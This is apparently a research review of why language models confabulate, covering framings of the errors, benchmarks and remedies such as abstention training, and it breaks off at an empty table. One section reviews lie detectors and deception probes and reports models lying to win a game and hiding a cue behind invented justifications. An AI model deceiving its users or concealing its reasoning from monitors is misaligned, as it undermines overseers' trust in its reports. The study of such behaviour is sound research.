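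Much of this agrees with Kalai and colleagues' argument that tests reward guessing. But pretraining does punish bad guesses, contrary to what Alexander claims. A model's loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If a birthday were a single token, a model that spread its probability evenly over 365 dates would have a loss of $\ln 365 \approx 5.9$. If it put 90% on one wrong date and spread the rest evenly over the others, its loss would be about 8.2. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for spreading its probability when it is ignorant.

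In a reply to readers on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says he sees no fundamental difference between asserting something he is 10% sure of and something he is almost certain of. He sees only important social rules about how to phrase each one, which a model's training does not consistently enforce. But a listener relies on that phrasing to know how far to trust the speaker.

### Do deception features activate?

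The claim that models *know* they are guessing needs evidence from inside the models. As evidence, Alexander says that researchers who observe a model while it hallucinates see features related to deception activate, so the model fails a lie detector test. The post does not name the research, though a reader's comment mentions a lie detector that it links to. No primary source appears to support the claim as he states it.

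The closest match is *Representation Engineering* (2023), whose lie detector Alexander described in an earlier post, *The Road To Honest AI*. The researchers instructed a model to be honest or dishonest about a set of true statements and found a direction in its activity that separated the two conditions with over 90% accuracy. Their detector sums dishonesty scores across the middle 20 layers. They report in one sentence that it can identify deliberate falsehoods, hallucinations and misleading statements, but give no detection rate for hallucinations there.

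A high score means the model's activity resembles its activity when someone has told it to be dishonest. The resemblance can arise without deceit, because an instructed lie and a wild guess have other things in common, such as a low chance of being true. The detector also reacted when the model was only discussing the consequences of lying. One of Alexander's readers asked whether such features encode deception or just uncertainty, and the published evidence doesn't rule out uncertainty.

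Features labelled "deception" are not a reliable sign that a model is lying. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which models from every family tested lied when it helped them win. Features automatically labelled as deception rarely activated during the lies, and steering more than 100 of them did not stop the lying. In a second test, unlabelled patterns of activity did separate deceptive from compliant responses, so the information may exist without a single feature for it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers the extreme case of a model that is just a huge table of stored responses, which could produce lies without any mechanism that is active whenever it lies.

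Detectors also tend to learn the particular kinds of lie they are trained on. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained models to recognise their own lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that probes often fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs, and that they respond to concepts that often accompany lies.

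Part of the difficulty is that researchers have often failed to separate lying from ignorance. *Can LLMs Lie* (2025) criticizes most earlier work for this, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks for the same reason. Probes are often more accurate than a model's own answers, which some researchers had taken as a sign of lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found that in many cases the probe was just better calibrated when the answer was uncertain. If a model states something with 95% confidence and a probe gives it 55%, both favor the same answer, and the model is overconfident rather than lying.

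### Information that a model may not use

Even a reliable internal sign of guessing would not show that the model knows it is guessing. Another of Alexander's readers pointed to imaging studies in which brain activity differed between true and false memories, even though people accepted both as real. The difference in activity did not mean that these people knew which memories were false. Likewise, a probe may detect a difference inside the model that has no effect on its answer.

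The lie-detector researchers met this problem with a different concept, how good or bad a situation is. The direction that classified situations most accurately in their tests had little or no effect on the model's behaviour when they strengthened or suppressed it. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* describes a feature that classified about as well as an ordinary probe, which scored 0.887, but steering it did not make the model better at choosing when to refuse. Removing 200 features did harm, raising wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and reducing correct ones from 8% to zero.

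The objection is weaker against the abstention directions, because adding or subtracting them changed what the model did. But steering can produce the words of an abstention without any recognition of ignorance. Kazei's steering made Qwen3-1.7B begin with a refusal phrase, usually one starting with "As", but only about a third of these openings became complete refusals, and in the rest the model went back to giving an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same word, without changing its internal activity, worked equally well. In this model, the directions may have done little more than select an opening word.

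### Asking the model

If a model's reports about itself were trustworthy, we could simply ask it whether it was guessing. Anthropic tested such reports in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) by placing a known concept in a model's internal activity and asking whether it noticed. In one example, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.1 that they might inject a thought. They recorded the activity that text in capital letters produces, subtracted the activity for a control text, and added the result while the model was answering. The model immediately reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

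With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect anything. So a report of an injected thought was very good evidence, but a denial was worth little. If the researchers inject a concept in half of the trials, the chance that one was present after a denial is still

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 44\%$$

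A second experiment tested whether models use such information without being asked to introspect. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply, and the model then called it an accident. When they also added the concept of bread to the model's internal activity at a point before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer apparently depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text.

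These experiments tested injected concepts, not missing facts, so they don't show that a model can report its own ignorance, but they do provide standards for judging an "I don't know". The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must be internal rather than inferred from the model's earlier output. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it, which Anthropic did not demonstrate directly. Qwen3-1.7B's refusals of questions about recent years may often be accurate, but they seem to fail the second standard because they depend on the date, not on whether the model knows the fact.

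Even when the main point of an introspective report is right, the rest may be confabulated. Opus 4.1 described the injected thought as "overly intense", and the researchers warn that such details may be embellishments with no basis in its internal state. Similarly, a chatbot that admits it was guessing could still invent an explanation of why it guessed.

Hopkins and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a star beside a wrong answer, after examples in which the starred answer was always correct. Some models chose the starred answer and then justified it from the subject matter without mentioning the star. The researchers counted these explanations as lies, but they also suggest that the process that writes the explanation may have no access to the process that chose the answer. In that case, the model would be inventing a plausible reason rather than concealing the real one.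 Models were also better at spotting lies when asked about another AI's transcript than when asked whether they themselves had lied. We would expect this if they were judging from the text rather than introspecting, but the researchers did not test the mechanism.

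## When do models confabulate, and which framing predicts it?

Looking inside a model requires access to its weights, which the developers of most commercial chatbots keep to themselves. But anyone can test a chatbot's behaviour by asking it different kinds of question and recording which ones it gets wrong. Each framing predicts a different pattern of errors:

| Framing | Errors should be common when | What would count against it |
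|---|---|---|
| Misperception | A name is familiar but the fact is missing | Just as many errors about names that nobody has heard of |
| Faulty inference | The answer takes many steps, or a usual pattern points the wrong way | Just as many errors on one-step questions with no misleading pattern |
| False testimony received | Many people repeat the same falsehood | Errors that match nothing anyone has written |
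| False testimony given | A wrong guess costs nothing and abstaining earns nothing | No change when abstaining is allowed or rewarded |
| Failure of memory | The training text seldom stated the fact | The same error rate for rare and common facts |

Some of these predictions overlap. For example, the misperception and memory framings both predict errors when a model is asked for an obscure fact about a famous person.

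### Four kinds of question that call for caution

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked 14 models 3,000 questions. A quarter of the questions were about people, places, works and ideas that the researchers had invented, a quarter were about events after the models' training data ended, and a quarter were about obscure facts. The rest came with a document from which the researchers had removed the answer. The models could not search the web or reason at length before answering.

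A program sorted the replies into abstentions, hedged answers, and unqualified answers that were right or wrong. An unqualified wrong answer is a confabulation. The shares for six of the models were:

| Model | Abstained or hedged | Right | Confabulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 10% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 10% | 32% |
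| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 9% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 7% | 65% |

The true rates are probably lower, because human labels for 560 of the replies implied that the program had overstated confabulation by about 15 percentage points on average. The ranking of the models was more reliable, and the four Claude models stayed on top under the human labels.

When the researchers put the missing answers back into 259 of the documents, only Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini got every question right. GPT-5.4-mini also gave three times as many right answers as Claude 3 Haiku on the main test, yet it confabulated more than five times as often. Neither poor reading nor a lack of knowledge can explain its higher rate. The main difference seems to be how readily each model answers when it doesn't have the fact.

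The researchers also asked each model, in a separate turn, how confident it was in its answer. Only about 12% of GPT-5.4-mini's unqualified answers were right, and its published scores imply that its average stated confidence in them was below 50%. About 9% of Gemma 4 31B's unqualified answers were right, but its average confidence was at least 65%. So GPT-5.4-mini often stated as fact answers that it rated as doubtful when asked, whereas Gemma greatly overestimated its chances of being right. The confidence figure for GPT-5.4-mini may be somewhat too low, because the program mistook some abstentions for answers and the models had been told to report zero confidence after abstaining.

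### Invented names, later events and obscure facts

Some models often confabulated when asked about things that don't exist. Scores on these questions ranged from 0.106 to 0.932, and three-quarters of the score depended on how often the model abstained or hedged. The lowest-scoring model must therefore have given unqualified answers to at least 86% of the questions, while the highest-scoring one abstained or hedged on at least 90%. If confabulation were mainly a matter of false familiarity, invented names should cause few errors, since no model has seen them before. A familiar-sounding name, such as an invented institute's, may explain some of the errors, but it can't easily explain such a large difference between models that saw the same names.

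Models that did badly on invented names also did badly on later events ($r = 0.95$) and on obscure facts ($r = 0.91$). These correlations suggest that readiness to answer is a fairly general trait of a model, at least when the answer would have to come from its weights.

The memory framing does better on obscure facts. The models gave an unqualified right answer to 23.6% of questions about these facts, compared with 4.8% of questions about later events, which they could only guess or predict. But Şenol and colleagues did not include well-known facts for comparison. They chose the obscure ones because models were unlikely to know them, without counting how often each appeared in any training text. The study therefore can't show how quickly errors increase as facts become rarer. The clearest evidence on that is still the simulations by Miao and Kearns, in which errors rose roughly in line with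 the share of facts seen only once.

A simple version of the memory framing also predicts that models should do worst on facts they have never seen, but of the four groups, the obscure facts, which the models might have seen once or twice, had the lowest average score. That score implies that the models abstained or hedged on at most 39% of the obscure questions, compared with 53% over the whole test, so they were less cautious about obscure facts than about most of the others.

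False familiarity could explain this, because the obscure questions were about real people and places that a model may partly recognise. The wording of the other questions could also explain it, because Kazei's small Qwen model declined only questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to vary the familiarity of the name, the rarity of the fact and the presence of a date separately.

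It would also help to know what the wrong answers about later events were, because the study doesn't distinguish between them. A model that names last year's champion is relying on outdated memory, while one that names a player who has never won anything is guessing.

### Invented citations

The most public examples of confabulation are court filings that cite nonexistent cases. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 instances in US courts by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one, the court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 after they cited 15 nonexistent cases and used eight made-up quotations. Lawyers' use of chatbots and the tracker's coverage may both have grown, so the increase doesn't show that models have become less reliable.

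The error rate seems to depend heavily on the subject. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its references on scientific topics with a broad consensus. Shao treats this as limited evidence, but it is what the memory framing predicts, since the training data contains a great deal about such topics. There may also be a simpler reason, which is that a well-studied topic has many real papers, so even a loosely remembered title is more likely to match one.

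Invented citations also follow statistical regularities, as the inferential framing predicts. They usually have plausible authors, a real journal or court, and a suitable year. But this does little to favour one framing over another, because pretraining rewards plausible text of every kind, and nearly every confabulation follows some regularity. An invented birthday, for example, is still a real calendar date. The prediction that errors grow with the number of steps is more specific, and it held for the running totals that Sinha and colleagues tested.

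### Values missing from a document

Şenol and colleagues had a better control for the questions with documents, comparing replies to the same document with and without the answer in it. Across 3,624 such comparisons, models abstained or hedged in 96.6% of cases when the answer was missing and gave the right answer in 99.2% when it was present. So the models very rarely misread these short texts, and they weren't just refusing everything.

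But the test made the gap easy to notice, because the researchers had replaced the missing answer with "[REDACTED]". Real contracts and search results rarely mark what they leave out. In Roig's much longer documents, which had no such marker, the median model invented answers to about a quarter of the trap questions. Judging by the scores, models abstained or hedged on at most about 91% of all 750 document questions, so the questions used in the comparison seem to have been easier than the rest.

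A model's performance on the document questions was almost unrelated to its performance on the other three groups, with correlations between −0.21 and 0.02. With only 14 models, though, the true correlations could be quite different. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented names and eleventh on documents, while Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented names and first on documents.

Anthropic's tests show a similar split. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights, reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions but is less likely than earlier models to "hallucinate inputs", which means describing material it never received. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for this kind of error. That model invented nothing in 93.8% of prompts with a missing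 attachment or an unfilled placeholder, and in 84.8% of prompts that assumed an ability it lacked, up from 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the latter.

The memory framing is little help here, because the right reply depends on noticing what the prompt lacks, not on any fact in the weights. If a model reads the document correctly and still supplies the missing value, it has either drawn an unsupported conclusion or asserted something without grounds, and we can't tell which from its answer alone.

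### How often do current models confabulate?

The main independent test of this is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed it to measure both whether models recall facts and whether they abstain when they don't know, across business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. A model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so it loses no points for abstaining.

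Scores have risen quickly. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026 that drops the questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.

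Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate,

$$H = \frac{W}{100 - A}$$

where $A$ is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly and $W$ the percentage it answers wrongly. The rest are abstentions and partly correct answers. This is the rate of confabulation among the questions a model fails to get right, so it is usually much higher than the share of all its answers that are wrong. The published figures can be converted into shares of all questions:

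| Model and version of the test | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, original | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 63.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, original | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 72.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

On v1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model. Gemini 4 Carbon knew fewer of the answers but gave less than a quarter as many wrong ones, because it abstained much more. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. (Voss gives a rate of 4.2% for Carbon, but this appears to be Argon's figure.)

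Accuracy alone can hide these differences. Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly, compared with about 46% for Opus 4.6. That is a large gain in knowledge, but these scores don't separate wrong answers from abstentions.

### Why accuracy and confabulation can move apart

A model's hallucination rate can rise as it learns more, even if it makes no new errors, because the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and abstentions combined. Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 30. Its rate is 10/40, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions on which it abstained, it gets 80 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 10, so its rate doubles to 10/20, or 50%.

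Something close to this happened with Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it attempted 93.4% of the questions and that its hallucination rate was nine points higher than Fable 5's. But its wrong answers increased by only about 1.8% of all questions, and its right answers increased by the same amount, so its score did not change. Claude Opus 5 also answered more often when it was uncertain. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%, while its overall score improved by 7.

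A model that stores little information can also get a low rate by declining to answer. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, with only about a billion weights. A model that small can't store much information about law or medicine, so it presumably abstained on nearly everything.

GPT-6 Astra is a more informative case. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that its hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was four points higher. A four-point gain in accuracy can't account for such a large fall, so most of the improvement must have come from abstaining or answering only in part where the older model would have guessed.

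This supports the framing of confabulation as false testimony by the model, because the number of false statements fell much more than the number of missing facts. But this comparison isn't an experiment, so either rewards for abstaining during training or a better internal signal of ignorance could have caused the change. In the tests by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models still had negative scores when the question included the penalty for errors.

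### Guesses that vary and falsehoods that recur

A single answer can't show whether a model is guessing or repeating something it has learned. Farquhar and colleagues published a way to find out in 2024, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method asks the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. It then groups the answers by meaning, using a second model to check whether each of two answers implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as one meaning. In the simplest version, the semantic entropy is

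$$SE = -\sum_C p(C)\,\ln p(C)$$

where $p(C)$ is the share of answers with meaning $C$. It is zero if all the answers agree and rises as they spread out. Some invented results for ten answers to each question show how it works:

| Question | Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France | Ten say Paris | 0 |
| An easy sum | Nine are right and one is wrong | 0.33 |
| A stranger's birthday | Ten different dates | 2.30 |
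| What happens if you break a mirror | Ten say seven years of bad luck | 0 |

The three dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday are of the third kind. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79 across the models and question sets that Farquhar and colleagues tested. Ordinary entropy, which counts a change of wording as a different answer, averaged 0.69.

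The method can't detect the last kind of error in the table. A model that has learned a superstition may repeat it every time, so its entropy can be as low as for a true answer. High entropy also doesn't always indicate ignorance, since a question such as "name a prime number" has many correct answers.

A model's answers can also vary when it has everything it needs to answer correctly. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which Rojas (2026) describes in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, tests whether models get easy questions right every time they are repeated. The best model scored 92.4%. Even very rare errors are enough to lower such a score, because a model with a 99.9% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would have only about a 90% chance of getting the same question right a hundred times in a row.

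It therefore helps to look at which answers recur as well as how much they vary. If most of the answers are right and a few are wrong, the model probably has the fact or skill and sometimes fails to use it. If no answer is much more common than the others, the model probably has no basis for an answer. A false answer that recurs may come from a false source, a strong association or a default guess. For example, if a model knows nothing about someone's birthday but usually guesses 1 January, its answers will also have low entropy.

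Retrieval can also make an error stable. Shao describes how, in February 2025, Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers as if it were true. A system that keeps finding that page could keep repeating its claim, though in this case the false testimony is easy to trace to the article.

Şenol and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes their results easier to reproduce but hides the difference between a wrong answer the model would repeat and a guess that would change on the next attempt. Some wrong answers change when someone rewords the question and others stay the same through every rewording tried, but this difference matters mainly for choosing a remedy.

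### Which predictions held?

For questions answered without documents, treating confabulation as false testimony by the model has predicted errors best. Models that answered the same questions differed several-fold in how often they confabulated, and differences in knowledge accounted for little of this. However, this framing is better at predicting which models will confabulate than which questions they will get wrong, because a cautious model and a reckless one can lack the same fact, and the framing doesn't explain why they lack it.

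Memory explains part of that. Models rarely knew obscure facts and almost never knew about later events. But the prediction that errors track how often a model has seen a fact was only partly right, because models were least cautious about facts they had probably seen a few times.

The misperception framing predicts confabulation less well. In some models, confabulation about invented names was at least as common as false familiarity would predict for well-known names, and models made very few errors when a short document contained the answer. The best remaining evidence for misperception is models' lack of caution about obscure facts.

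The testimonial framing fits errors that repeat popular misconceptions or false web pages, but it doesn't fit invented entities or most invented citations, because no source had described them. The inferential framing fits errors in long calculations. The tests of factual recall provide little evidence for or against it, because most of their questions don't differ in the number of steps they require.

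When a model confidently gets an obscure fact wrong, researchers can't yet tell whether it answered because the name was familiar or because it faintly remembered the fact. When a model keeps giving the same false answer, researchers would have to search the training text to tell whether the model read the falsehood there or put it together itself, because repeated sampling can't distinguish the two.

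## Which remedies work on which errors?

Each framing implies a different remedy. If a remedy corrects some errors but not others, that is evidence about what went wrong in each case.

| Framing | Remedy | When it should do little |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception | Clearer input | The model already takes in the prompt correctly |
| Faulty inference | Reasoning in steps, with checks | The answer takes only one step |
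| False testimony received | Better sources | No source ever stated the falsehood |
| False testimony given | Rewards for abstention | Nothing in the model indicates that it is guessing |
| Failure of memory | A new cue, or a document that states the fact | Neither the weights nor the document contains the fact |

Clearer input and step-by-step reasoning each work well on some errors. A one-sentence warning removed the errors about celebrities' names that Wang and Song had found, and Qwen2.5-32B became much better at judging valid arguments with absurd conclusions when it reasoned first. These two remedies probably help less with the most familiar kind of confabulation, a wrong answer to a short factual question, because the wording is usually clear already and there are few steps to check. Better sources may also help less than hoped, because models seldom tell reliable sources from unreliable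 ones unprompted.

### Asking again in other words

When a model gets a factual question wrong, the easiest remedy to try is rewording the question. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) used rewording to test whether a model can access the fact. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA, without any documents. They also generated 30 paraphrases of each question that added no hints, and combined these with three instructions and five settings for random sampling, which gave 450 ways of asking each question.

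If a model got the original question wrong but gave the right answer to any of the variations, the error was recoverable. Kim and colleagues call this a "semantic illusion", after a question psychologists have asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People readily answer "two", although they know that Noah built the ark. If the model was wrong every time and never expressed doubt, the error was persistent, and they reserve the word "confabulation" for this group. If the model never got the question right but admitted at least once that it didn't know, they classed the question as open uncertainty.

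They then repeated the labelling with a fourth instruction, which asked for the most likely answer but allowed the model to say "I don't know". The wrong answers divided as follows:

| Instructions | Persistent | Recoverable | Openly uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| With permission to say "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Permission to say "I don't know" hardly affected the recoverable errors, but it turned most of the persistent ones into open uncertainty. The view that confabulation is false testimony by the model would predict this, since the models had been asserting things that they would decline to assert if allowed. However, the table overstates how well permission works, because a single "I don't know" among all the variations was enough for an error to be labelled open uncertainty. The models may still have guessed on most attempts.

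The label "recoverable" also overstates how easily these errors can be fixed. In the median case, Gemma answered about 5 of the 30 paraphrases correctly and Llama about 4, so a user who rewords the question once will usually get another wrong answer, and won't know when an answer is right. Some of the recoveries may also be luck. A model that picked birthdays at random would have about a 71% chance of getting the right one at least once in 450 attempts, and Kim and colleagues would then count its ignorance as a recoverable error. Luck might explain 4 or 5 correct answers out of 30 when there are only six or seven possible answers, but not when there are hundreds.

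The test takes little compute. Ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as 30 ($\kappa \approx 0.8$), and more paraphrases can only move an error from persistent to recoverable. Yet when Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, most of those that concluded that a model needed outside knowledge had never checked whether rewording the prompt would be enough.

### Fourteen methods on three kinds of wrong answer

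Kim and colleagues next ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors and counted their successes separately for each label. Seven of the methods look for signs of uncertainty in the model's wording, its internal activity or disagreement between several answers. On average, these methods corrected 29.5% of the recoverable errors they flagged and 3.9% of the persistent ones. Methods that add outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors.

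Under the answer-only instructions, the uncertainty-based methods missed about a third of both kinds of error. They missed half of the few errors that stayed persistent after the models had permission to decline. Signals from internal activity were the best of the three at finding persistent errors, and signals in the wording were the worst, because a confident answer contains no expression of doubt. Comparing several answers, as semantic entropy does, worked best for correcting recoverable errors.

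Kim and colleagues argue that this result doesn't simply follow from how the labels are defined. If a persistent error is by definition one that rewording can't correct, methods that reword the question are bound to fail on it. They reply that the methods received only the original question, never the paraphrases or the labels, and that the gap also appears in methods that don't reword anything, such as those that change how the model picks each token.

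This answers the simplest version of the objection, but the labels also sort questions by difficulty. If a model already answers 5 of 30 paraphrases correctly, almost anything that disturbs its output has some chance of producing the right answer, a much better chance than if it fails in every variation. The contrast between 30% and 4% may therefore partly measure the same thing twice. The 20% for outside knowledge is better evidence, because the correct answer could come from outside the model, as it should under the memory framing when the weights lack a fact.

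The study has other limits. Both models are small, all the questions are short and factual, and results vary widely between methods (the standard deviation around the 3.9% average is 7.3 points). Only three methods add outside knowledge, and at least two of them are unlike ordinary web search. One transfers evidence from a larger model to a smaller one, and another comes from research on editing facts into a model's weights. The proportions could also differ greatly in the largest models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested but often failed to recall them, so more of these models' errors may be recoverable.

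### Does the remedy supply a route to the facts?

Two months earlier, *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) proposed a theory of why remedies work so unevenly. Reynolds argues that a remedy should help only where it gives the system access to facts that the task requires and the system can't otherwise reach. Reynolds defines the system as the model plus any documents, tools, checkers and human reviewers that can still affect the answer.

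Reynolds distinguishes inherited correction from live correction. People have checked and revised much of what they have written, and a model trained on that text inherits the benefit, as long as the revisions aimed at the truth. A model trained on propaganda also inherits many revisions, but they were made to persuade. Live correction requires a route by which a new fact can still change the answer. After training, a model with no documents or tools may be right about the capital of France, but it can't find out who won yesterday's match. Similarly, a model that learned arithmetic from a program that checked its sums has inherited those corrections, but it can't tell whether today's sales figure is right.

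A live route isn't always enough to correct an error. The relevant fact has to reach the system, which must be able to detect a conflict with its answer. The check must not repeat the original mistake, and it must be specific enough to guide a correction. Finally, something has to change the answer in time. Reynolds gives the example of a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly reports when the readings drift. If everyone ignores the alerts, the system meets every condition except the last.

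Reynolds reports no experiments on models but proposes several. In one, researchers would ask a model some medical questions that published guidelines can settle and others that depend on a current measurement of the patient. Retrieval should help with the first set and a measuring tool with the second. If retrieval alone helped equally with both, that would count against Reynolds's theory. Reynolds concedes that the simpler theory that remedies work by supplying relevant information predicts the same pattern.

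Comparing a model's answers with one another can make them more consistent but adds no facts. In existing data, such methods worked best on recoverable errors. Methods that used only the model rarely corrected persistent errors, while outside knowledge corrected some of them.

The need for an independent check also helps explain when a model can correct itself. Reynolds measures independence by how often the checker repeats an error from the first answer. GPT-4 could usefully check its own arithmetic and flight routes, because it seldom repeated its false claims when Zhang and colleagues asked about them in new sessions. It would not be useful for checking a birthday it had never learned.

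Two results fit less well. In Kim and colleagues' tests, outside knowledge corrected a larger share of the recoverable errors than of the persistent ones, although the persistent ones should have needed it more. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added material often lacked the missing fact. Reynolds allows for this with his term "decorative retrieval", in which a search returns something that looks relevant but is out of date, incomplete or about something else. This explanation is plausible, since facts a model never learned are probably also harder to find. But researchers could explain any retrieval failure this way unless they check whether the material contained the answer.

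The other awkward result is that permission to say "I don't know" turned most of the persistent errors into open uncertainty, even though it gave the model no route to any fact. Arguing against the view that chatbots are bullshitters, Reynolds writes that the problem calls for a route and not a better attitude. This is true if the aim is to get more answers right. But a user who asks for a stranger's birthday would also be better off with an admission of ignorance than with a false date, and the model needs no new facts to admit ignorance.

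### Stating the price of a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on questions that stated how confident a model should be before answering. The models abstained more as this threshold rose, but at high thresholds they still answered too often to score above zero. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) investigated whether a rise in abstention shows that a model is following the rule.

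Moon tested 12 versions of four open models, each with 3 to 8 billion weights, on 500 trivia questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only the answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% *lowered* abstention, by 0.8 percentage points with that line and 5.5 points without it.

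The limited room for abstention to rise above 91% doesn't explain the result, because four other models had abstention rates between 38% and 66% with the additional line, and raising the threshold increased these by at most 3.4 points. The models' poor sense of how likely they are to be correct doesn't fully explain it either. Moon also showed the smaller models one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it. Their choices barely changed with the threshold, although the rule is to give an answer with a 70% probability of being correct at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%.

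The wording of a prompt seems to have much more influence than the threshold it states. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a prompt stating a threshold worked for GPT-4o but had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%.

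These results complicate the evidence for the testimonial framing. If a model guesses because guessing is rewarded, it should become more cautious when the penalty for an error rises. The models in Moon's study became more cautious when the prompt listed abstention as a possible reply, but the size of the penalty had little effect.

### Training models to abstain

Developers can also penalize wrong answers more than abstentions during post-training. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers to a question and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that rewarding right answers and treating everything else as wrong quickly reduced abstention to almost nothing. Models continued to abstain when the reward for abstaining was set between those for right and wrong answers.

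The three-way reward can also fail in the opposite direction, by making a model abstain too often. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1, and a model's eight attempts at a question include six errors and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.75, so the abstentions are better than average and training makes them more common. Early in training, this may happen on many questions before the model has had a chance to learn to answer them. According to *KARL* (2026), the model can end up abstaining on everything. All eight attempts at a question then earn the same reward, so none is better than average and learning stops.

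*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstention can substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjusted the reward according to the model's confidence, which they estimated from its own attempts at each question. This did better than a fixed three-way reward on only 17 of 31 sets of questions, though it did not reduce accuracy.

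Other attempts have achieved less. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B with four variants of reinforcement learning, three times each, and found no consistent improvement. But each run used only 504 questions, so the result is weak evidence of what a large developer could do.

Moon trained OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion weights, on examples of when to answer at stated thresholds of 50% and 90%, but the model didn't learn a stable habit of admitting ignorance. It answered 31% of new questions at a threshold of 50%, but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 30%. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 1%, but more than 90% when Moon added a line asking it to reply in a few words.

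Commercial models can abstain often. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions on a multilingual test of facts wrongly, the lowest rate of the models compared, and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%, so it got at most a third right. Abstaining misled users less than wrong answers would have, but it didn't give them the facts.

### Letting something else decide

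A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and add a filter that withholds some of its answers. Moon tried a simple filter in which the model answered every question and then judged, in a new session, whether its answer was correct. Moon used questions with known answers to convert this judgement into a probability of correctness, and showed the answer only if the probability was above a threshold. The table compares the filter with the prompt that offered "I abstain".

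| Threshold | Answered with the prompt | Of these, right | Answered with the filter | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
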